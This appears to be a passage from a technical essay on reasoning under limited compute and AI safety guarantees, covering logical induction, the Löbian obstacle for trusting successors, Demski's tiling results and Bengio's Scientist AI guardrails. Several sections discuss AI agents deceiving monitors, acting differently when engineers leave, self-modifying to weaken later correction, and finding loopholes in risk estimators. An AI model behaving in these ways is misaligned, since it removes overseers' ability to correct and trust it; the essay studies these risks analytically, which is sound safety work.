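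Something similar happens with rewards alone. Q-learning, a popular method for training AI systems by trial and error, estimates the reward each action will lead to and values a situation by the highest estimate. That estimate is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. A later algorithm, double Q-learning, reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. The Open Philanthropy adviser who criticised inductive coherence cited work on this bias as an example of research that seemed more promising than limit theorems. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI.

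Christiano's argument still holds against this objection if we apply his premises as stated. A has information about how rewarding each plan looks when it rates the plan's safety. If its estimate for every plan is as good as that information allows, it will rate the ten tempting plans as less safe than the rest. So the example shows that calibration over all plans isn't enough for safety, but not that an agent satisfying premise 2 would choose badly. The ratings need to be reliable among the plans the agent would choose, and multicalibration can require this if the designers include those plans as a group in the collection.

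Logical inductors have a form of this protection, because Garrabrant and colleagues extend their result on unbiasedness from feedback to cover expected values. A fast rule can give weight only to days on which the prices rank a particular kind of plan highest, so if feedback arrives promptly enough, the average error on those plans also goes to zero in the limit. But the agent might carry out many unsafe plans before the error becomes small.

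For the same reason, the 3,000 resolved cases used to test an agent have to be plans it selected the same way it will in use. A clean record on randomly drawn plans wouldn't rule out a fault that appears only in the plans the agent ranks highest.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Guarantees about the limit help an agent only if it can still use its corrected beliefs. If the two valves open and the plant is destroyed, the agent's probability that the program was safe will go to 0, as eventual correctness requires, but too late to save the plant. A logical inductor may hold any beliefs during a finite stretch of days, so the logical induction criterion doesn't protect against irreversible actions taken in that stretch.

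An expected-value calculation can partly account for irreversibility. If a failure would also end the agent's chance to earn another 100,000 units, the loss is 101,000 and the threshold falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.001 percent. Abstaining also becomes more attractive, because an agent that waits can still act later. But meeting the lower threshold requires a record of about 300,000 cases without a failure, and for some irreversible actions, such as handing control to a new kind of AI, there may be no past cases.

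Self-modification can remove the means of correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can change what they can represent, how they update and which changes they accept. Such an agent can keep performing well in the short term while making later feedback less effective, so its record would look good while people were losing their ability to correct it.

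Christiano thinks that this kind of error is rare and fairly easy to catch. The most worrying mistakes conceal themselves. To do so, a mistake would have to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises, which ordinary bugs seldom do. Earlier versions can monitor their successors, and developers can check a successor's calculations for signs that it is deciding when to deceive. He also thinks it unlikely that one unexpected situation would make several supervisory systems fail at once.

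Adding supervisors helps more when they miss different failures. Three supervisors that each miss 10 percent of failures will all miss the same failure only 0.1 percent of the time if their misses are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they share the same blind spots. Relying on observation is also difficult because intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, and often do so deliberately, as Abram Demski notes in a description of his current research, MATS's *Abram Demski*. Unlike a bridge that has carried 3,000 lorries, an agent might change its behaviour because the engineers have left.

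### Why demanding proof fails too

A designer who takes these objections seriously might go back to requiring proof. Agent A would take an action only if it could prove in a fixed theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. This rule causes a problem when A considers building a successor B that reasons in T and follows the same rule.

A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B is built to work out things that A hasn't. A's trust has to rest on B's general properties and not on a forecast of what B will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this requirement the Vingean Principle and credit it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. To meet it, A would have to reason that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that b will therefore be safe. A can know the first step from B's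 design, but T can't prove the second, that whatever it proves is true.

The reason is Löb's theorem. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "not φ" can't lead to a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

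Let φ be "b is safe". A can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. It can't prove this in general for actions it hasn't examined, so it can't approve B. This is called the Löbian obstacle, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it as being unable to form trust by proving that a successor's conclusions will be true. The obstacle also applies to A's own future, since tomorrow's A is a successor that reasons in T. Christiano says it isn't clear why such an agent should think its own continued existence is valuable.

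One approach is to give A a stronger theory that includes the axiom that T's theorems are true. A can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only successors that use a weaker theory, so the theory weakens with each generation. A reviewer suggested starting with a theory strong enough to last for any finite number of generations. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but misses the underlying problem, and that an attempt to build agents out of separately improvable modules hadn't helped with that problem either. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a program accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe. A small change to the set-up restores its self-trust.

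An agent that waits for proof may therefore turn down a good successor forever, no matter how long it computes.

Christiano thinks the obstacle comes from asking for too much. People trust their own judgement as far as their experience supports, rather than as an axiom. They treat it like a wise colleague's opinion, which is good evidence but can be outweighed by further evidence. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers agreed that reasoners who judge their own reliability this way probably won't meet the obstacle. Soares mostly agreed too, but he thought that if an agent's rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. He wanted a theory that showed how trusting oneself like a colleague could be consistent.

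### Trusting one's later beliefs

Logical induction supplies part of such a theory. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns a sequence of statements φ_n and a later day f(n) on which the inductor will have thought for longer. Roughly, as n grows,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose a logical inductor now doubts that the control program is safe. Its current probability that the program is safe, conditional on its later giving that claim more than 99.9 percent, will still be at least about 99.9 percent. A logical inductor can come to expect that the claims it will find very likely are very likely, whereas a proof-based agent can't establish that everything it will prove is true.

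The exact theorem is slightly weaker, because some statements refer to the later beliefs themselves. Let φ be "my probability for this statement on day f(n) will be below 50 percent". If the later probability is exactly 50 percent, φ is false, so the reasoner should not defer to that probability. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p. A logical inductor gives φ a probability close to 0 conditional on the later probability being exactly 50 percent, but about 50 percent conditional on it being extremely close to 50 percent. It generally defers to its later probabilities while still identifying cases where they must be wrong. Christiano similarly says that if he learned he gave 49 percent to "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", he would change his mind and believe it.

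A related theorem shows that the inductor's probability today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The agent with an hour to spare relied on this property when its estimate of 0.5 percent was the average of 5 percent and 0.05 percent, weighted by how likely it was to reach each one. A reasoner without this property might expect more thought to lower its estimate of the risk, in which case it could have lowered the estimate already.

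Logical inductors also learn to trust theories they can't prove consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that Peano arithmetic yields no contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer tends to 1, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is enough for some safety claims. Suppose a finite calculation would expose a control program if it were unsafe. A proof that an unsafe program is safe would then contradict the record of that calculation. So an agent that is nearly sure there is no contradiction of that length can be nearly sure that a successor's proof of safety is right. The theorem alone does little to recommend logical inductors, because a reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it was refuted would satisfy it too. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a fast program can write out a sequence of inconsistent theories,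 a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is very long.

All these theorems hold only from some unknown day onwards. They also concern the reasoner's trust in its own later probabilities, whereas Christiano's A has to judge what B will want and do. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions.

### Trust as leaving well alone

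Demski has worked on both gaps. In *seeking collaborators*, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities seem strong enough and rely on tricks that are less suspicious. He thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system, under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, than to try to prove every action safe.

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, the first doesn't prefer to modify the second. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves and so doesn't want to remove those properties. Demski and colleagues prove several results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

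Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Any plan that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some plan that doesn't. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and therefore has no later self to trust.

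A more realistic agent makes each decision when it arises. Suppose it could modify itself today so as to force a particular choice tomorrow. Their argument compares the expected values of four things it might do:

act today and force tomorrow's choice
= act today and make that same choice tomorrow anyway
≤ act today and make the best possible choice tomorrow
≤ act today and make whatever choice seems best tomorrow.

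The last line describes what an unmodified agent does, so forcing the choice gains nothing. The agent only needs to know how it will choose tomorrow, not what it will choose, so the result respects the Vingean Principle. The theorem currently covers only modifications that fix a single later choice.

The final step assumes that the choice that seems best tomorrow will be worth at least as much as the best choice available. Demski and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Selection also undermines the assumption, because when an agent picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, that option is usually worth less than its estimate. An agent that knew this about itself might reasonably want to restrict its own future choices.

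An informal follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the assumption fail by an amount ε and shows that no self-modification then looks better by more than ε. In the control-program example, misjudging the chance of failure by about 0.1 percentage points produces an error of 1 unit. A learning agent would have to make ε shrink over time, which the argument doesn't guarantee. Demski and colleagues expect that some restriction will always be necessary for modifications that permanently change infinitely many later choices, because no agent can observe all the consequences in finite time. Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a further paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

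These theorems still assume that the agent can calculate its own expected values. Demski and colleagues want to replace that assumption with logical induction. The difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that extra conditions on those first beliefs would lead to a more realistic theorem, though still a "woefully unrealistic" one.

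## The Scientist AI Predictor and its limited compute

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his research organisation LawZero want to use it for scientific prediction and as a check on other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that it can be accurate and safe. Some of their claims are about a reasoner with unlimited compute, and others are about a neural network partway through training. The difference matters for any statement whose truth the network can't yet determine.

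### The ideal posterior and its approximation

The ideal posterior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian with unlimited compute would hold, given a prior and a dataset. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how some facts cause others, and it might favour models with short descriptions. Models that explain the data well gain weight. The ideal probability of a statement is the average of the probabilities the models give it, weighted by how plausible each model is.

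Training then fits a neural network, the Predictor Q, to these probabilities. Given a statement y and a context x, it outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the ideal probability of y given x.

The dataset separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of completed computations count as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that somebody said it. The output of a quick run such as prg(3) could be a fact, but Goldbach's conjecture would enter only as something that Goldbach proposed in a letter. The conjecture itself is then a latent statement, one whose truth value the data don't record and the Predictor has to estimate. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that this separation should stop the Predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from.

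Training also must not depend on what happens after people use the Predictor's answers, so that it never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. The training loss, J, is zero if Q matches the ideal posterior on every query and positive otherwise.

Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They say that an honest Predictor can still be wrong. The ideal posterior can be wrong because there is too little data or the prior is bad. Q can also be wrong because it had too little compute to match the ideal posterior, and more compute helps only with this second problem.

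### Proof sketches as latent statements

The Predictor can answer a query immediately or with the help of the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes latent statements relevant to the query. Q supplies the probabilities of these statements, and the system samples their truth values several times and averages the resulting answers. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate answer does.

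Suppose Q immediately gives a conjecture 60 percent, and the Explainer then proposes a lemma that would nearly prove it. If Q gives the lemma 90 percent, and gives the conjecture 95 percent if the lemma is true and 30 percent if it is false, the new answer is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5 percent.

The answer has changed without any new data. But the lemma may be just as unproved as the conjecture, in which case the new answer is reliable only if Q's 90 percent is well calibrated. If only 40 percent of the lemmas that Q rates at 90 percent are true, the answer should have been 56 percent. Khaitan and colleagues found this kind of mistake behind many of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's failures.

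Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise a sketch whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other. That would catch some bad sketches, but the probabilities in this example are consistent whether or not the 90 percent is calibrated.

### When the system withholds an answer

Q always outputs a number. A surrounding program, the scaffold, releases or withholds this answer, using Q as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H. The scaffold queries Q for the probability of H if the answer is released and if it isn't, and converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

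In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user gets "noprediction".

A threshold on log-odds limits how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm. With α = 0.6, the guardrail would withhold an answer that doubled a one-in-a-million risk but release one that raised a risk from 10 to 15 percent. An agent that weighs expected losses would care far more about the second answer, so α can't replace a limit on the absolute risk.

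The guardrail withholds answers based on how dangerous they are, not how uncertain they are. If a user asks about Goldbach's conjecture, it will release a probability of 50 percent as readily as one of 99.9 percent, provided neither seems likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when the approximation error is large, and they describe a classifier that answers "True", "False" or "Unknown" depending on how close Q's probability is to 0 or 1. Abstaining requires an estimate of the error, and the classifier works only if Q's extreme probabilities are reliable.

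### What to answer about an unproved conjecture

If the dataset contains the text of prg and the rules of arithmetic, then either "prg(12) = 1" or its negation follows from them, so a posterior that respects logic gives the statement probability 1 or 0. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and list code outputs, proved theorems and "other deductive consequences" of the data among the statements whose ideal probability may be 0 or 1. The ideal posterior is therefore logically omniscient about such statements, but a Predictor with one minute of compute can't be. An instruction to approximate the ideal posterior doesn't imply that the Predictor should answer 50 percent.

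The condition on the training loss doesn't determine whether a Predictor with limited compute is calibrated either. Consider statements of the form "this decimal of π is a 7", for decimals too far out to compute, and suppose that a tenth of them are true. If the network can't tell the statements apart, it has to give them all the same probability. A loss that averages the squared distance from the ideal posterior is smallest when that probability is 10 percent. A loss that averages the absolute distance is smallest at 0, because raising the probability above 0 moves it closer to the ideal posterior for one statement in ten and further away for the other nine. Both losses are zero only at the ideal posterior, so with unlimited compute they would produce the same Predictor. With limited compute, the squared loss produces a calibrated Predictor, while the absolute loss produces one that gives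 0 to unproved truths, as the proof enumerator does.

Only the first Predictor fits the paper's description of honesty, but both satisfy the formal condition on J. A designer who wants calibrated answers with a fixed amount of compute has to require calibration separately, for example by choosing a proper scoring rule.

It is also unclear whether the ideal posterior, as formally defined, has to respect arithmetic. The definition represents each statement as a true-or-false variable and enforces the meanings of "and" and "not" as well as the equations of the causal models. Bengio and colleagues remark that they don't handle logical constraints "natively". If a prior treats "prg(12) = 1" as a free variable, the statement's ideal probability could be 30 percent, much as in Garber's framework. That would avoid omniscience, but the target would depend on an arbitrary choice of prior, and a Predictor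 that matched it exactly could still be badly calibrated.

Bengio and colleagues say in a short remark that establishing that a statement follows from the data can take a lot of compute, so they don't assume that Q can identify such statements. Q matches the ideal posterior on these statements only as far as its compute allows. They rely on a property called epistemic caution to control the gap between Q and the posterior.

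### Epistemic caution

A Predictor fails to be cautious on a query if it is nearly certain of an answer and the ideal posterior isn't. For a margin ρ between 0 and 1, the failures are the queries on which

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while the ideal probability is below 1 − ρ, or
Q < ρ/2 while the ideal probability is above ρ.

With ρ = 10 percent, Q fails if it gives more than 95 percent to something whose ideal probability is under 90 percent, or less than 5 percent to something whose ideal probability is over 10 percent. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of users' queries on which Q fails goes to zero as training compute increases.

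If the ideal probability is 0 or 1, a failure is a confident mistake. Answering 50 percent to "prg(12) = 1" is sensible and never counts as a failure. However, the definition also permits a Predictor that answers 50 percent to everything, and it doesn't determine whether an answer of 70 percent should be 60 percent.

The proof that training produces caution starts from the fact that Q is more than ρ/2 away from the ideal probability on every failure. Bengio and colleagues assume that the share of queries on which Q is off by more than any fixed amount goes to zero with more training, so the share of failures must go to zero too. This assumption is much stronger than the conclusion, because it requires Q to eventually settle nearly every decidable statement that users ask about, while caution requires only that Q not be confidently wrong. The proof also doesn't show how much training is enough,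 and the paper notes that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare queries.

The paper defines a finite version of the property, which would be more useful. It requires failures to make up at most a share ε of all queries, but the paper doesn't prove that any amount of training achieves this. Researchers could measure ε on statements that have since been settled, but they would need to check the confident answers separately. With ε = 1 percent, a Predictor that was confident about only 2 percent of queries could be wrong about half of those and still meet the requirement.

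The paper also proposes a safety margin. Suppose Q is within δ of the ideal probability except in a small share β of cases. To keep the ideal probability of harm below 0.1 percent with δ = 0.04 percentage points, the scaffold would act only if Q were below 0.06 percent. This works well when the ideal probability is a moderate risk, such as the chance that a pump breaks down. But logic already determines whether the control program at the water-treatment plant is safe, so the ideal probability of harm is 0 or 1. If Q gives 0.05 percent to an unsafe program, the error is 99.95 percentage points, which is too large for any useful margin to cover, so such cases have to fall within β. The agent still needs to know what share of the programs that Q rates as safe are unsafe, and calibration on that group would supply this.

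Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this "computational uncertainty" to future work. They point out that "the ideal probability of y lies between 10 and 20 percent" is itself a mathematical statement that is either true or false, so a user could query Q about it. But Q would have to answer with the same limited compute, and if the network missed an argument about y the first time, it may miss it again.

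### Claims in the limit and claims during training

The paper's safety results concern the trained Predictor behind its guardrail. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that always returns "noprediction". The probabilities in this comparison come from the ideal posterior, so the results don't cover hazards whose probability it gets wrong.

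Appendix A shows that as training compute grows, Q approaches the ideal posterior, so the risk from Q behind its guardrail approaches the risk from the ideal posterior behind the same guardrail. If the risk from the ideal posterior is acceptable, the system is safe in the limit. This result doesn't apply to a network trained with finite compute.

The main theorem applies at every step of training. It sorts Predictors into bands with similar values of the loss J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step,

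chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training (R) and training multiplies that share by at most a million (C), the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, and that R should be small because the harms they consider require many errors in the same direction. They don't calculate either number for any specific harm, and they say neither can be computed directly in practice.

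| Claim | When it applies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident mistakes become rare | In the limit of training compute | Q converges to the ideal posterior on nearly all queries |
| Q classifies deducible statements as well as the ideal posterior | In the limit of data and compute | Informative data and convergence |
| The guarded system's risk is acceptable | In the limit of training compute | Convergence, and an acceptable risk under the ideal posterior |
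| Training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor | At every training step | C × R is small for the chosen harm |

The one result about a Predictor that is still in training therefore doesn't concern its accuracy on unproved statements. Bengio and colleagues place harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute" outside the scope of their safety argument, along with corrections to the accuracy claims for finite data and compute. If Q wrongly rates the control program as safe and both valves open, that mistake destroys the plant, and the safety argument isn't meant to prevent it.

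The distinction between coordinated and uncoordinated mistakes is also unclear, because a single mistake can cause many errors that line up without any hidden goal. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it misjudges safety on 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent chance of 1 percent, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10^(−20,000). The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network short of compute could accept a false general claim about which advice is harmless and repeat that mistake in every conversation. Such a Predictor counts as dangerous under the paper's definition, which depends only on the resulting harm. The theorem therefore covers it, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare is much weaker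 when one mistake can produce all the errors.

### Bounds on harm from an exact posterior

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), gives a more explicit guarantee. It looks for an upper limit on the risk of an action when one of several theories of the world is true but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates may give a figure that is too low if most of them put the risk lower than the true theory does. The most pessimistic estimate can't be too low, but relying on it would mean that a very implausible theory could block any action. The paper's guardrails therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still reasonably plausible.

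The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 90 percent and predicts a 1 percent chance of harm, while theory B has 10 percent and predicts 50 percent. B has the larger product, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 50 percent, whereas the weighted average of the two predictions is 5.9 percent.

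After some finite number of observations, the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, another theory can have a larger product of probability and predicted harm only by predicting more harm, so the guardrail never underestimates the risk. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

The second result drops the independence assumption and holds at all times from the first observation onward. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Nobody can expect to profit from holding the share, so the chance that its price ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

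The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, and it uses the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so it never underestimates the risk.

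This guarantee holds from the start, unlike those of logical induction, which begin on some unknown day. But it can make the guardrail extremely cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 1 percent, α must be below about 1 in 100,000. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and the prior halves with each bit, α must be below about 8 × 10^(−33), so an alarming theory with almost no support could block an action.

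Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, which ended the game. With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The theorem gives a guarantee in this game only if α is below about 0.1 percent, so it doesn't cover the less cautious settings that earned more reward.

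Both results need the exact posterior probability of every theory, which is easy to calculate for 1,024 theories and infeasible for theories of the whole world. They also need the exact chance of harm under each theory. Suppose the guardrail at the water-treatment plant already has the control program's code and inputs, so that only the correct theory is left. That theory assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to both valves opening, but the guardrail has to run the full simulation to determine which. The bound is correct but can't help anyone who has to decide before the simulation ends. Bengio and colleagues list efficient estimation of the posterior and the effect of approximation errors among their open problems, and they worry that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

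### How a network with finite compute can go wrong

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the fullest account of how a real network can approximate exact inference. Exact inference requires a sum over an exponential number of possible explanations. They propose doing most of the computation once, during training, so that the network can answer quickly and then refine its answer with further reasoning if there is time.

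A network can be trained towards the ideal posterior even if nobody knows what that posterior is. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. Training can check whether the network's probabilities have the right proportions on theories that the network generates itself, so it can continue for as long as compute is available. With a loss of exactly zero, the network would match the ideal posterior. In this sense, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that more compute means more trustworthy answers.

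At any finite stage, the network can fail in two ways. First, it may have found a good theory but have some of the details wrong. The proposed remedy is to estimate the size of the error, put an interval around each probability and use a stricter threshold for risky actions. Second, it may have missed a good theory altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the network to a visually impaired person who looks for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter and can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Giving the network every theory that human scientists have proposed would help, but the best theory may not be among them.

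The second failure is worse for a guardrail. If the network has missed the only theory that predicts an action is dangerous, its probability of harm will be too low, and an interval calculated from the theories it has found could easily be too low as well. The 2024 guarantee also fails then, because the set of plausible theories no longer contains the true one.

With limited compute, the network also tends to underestimate how well a theory fits the data when the theory requires a lot of computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this as useful because it explains why a scientist would use chemistry for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics. But it also makes the network's error relative to the ideal posterior systematic rather than random. A danger that only shows up in a simulation that requires a lot of compute will tend to get too little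 weight, and a safety margin based on the network's average error would not account for this.

### Criticism and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay about the 2024 harm bound, accepts the proofs but objects to the condition that the true theory be on the list of theories with a prior probability above zero. The bound guarantees nothing unless this condition holds. Checking it for a system that works in the open world would require showing that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which the essay says is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

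The objection holds for the harm bound. Bengio and colleagues note that without the condition, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth when observations are independent. But the closest theory might fit nearly all the data and still be wrong about the rare event that causes harm.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this in their 2026 paper by including computer programs of any length among the causal models. They argue that every known scientific model can be written as such a program, so a correct model should be on the list. This makes the condition more plausible than it would be with a short list, which might leave out the truth, but it requires more compute. A longer list also lowers the prior probability of the true theory, so the second guardrail has to be more cautious. And no program can calculate an exact posterior over all possible programs.

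Other critics doubt the project as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an AI agent. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, also reports the worry that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

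Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and data are finite. On accuracy, they reply that their guarantees are asymptotic, as is standard in learning theory, and that the Explainer, conservative margins and abstention will deal with the remaining error. But the margins and the rule for abstaining both depend on the size of that error, which nobody yet knows how to measure. On safety, they reply that a shortage of compute doesn't give the Predictor a reason to steer the world. This is a good reply if the worry is about hidden goals.

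Designers could start to measure that error for statements like "prg(12) = 1" by scoring a Predictor on completed computations left out of its training data. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and doesn't specify a complete algorithm for preparing the data, so there are no such scores for Scientist AI yet.
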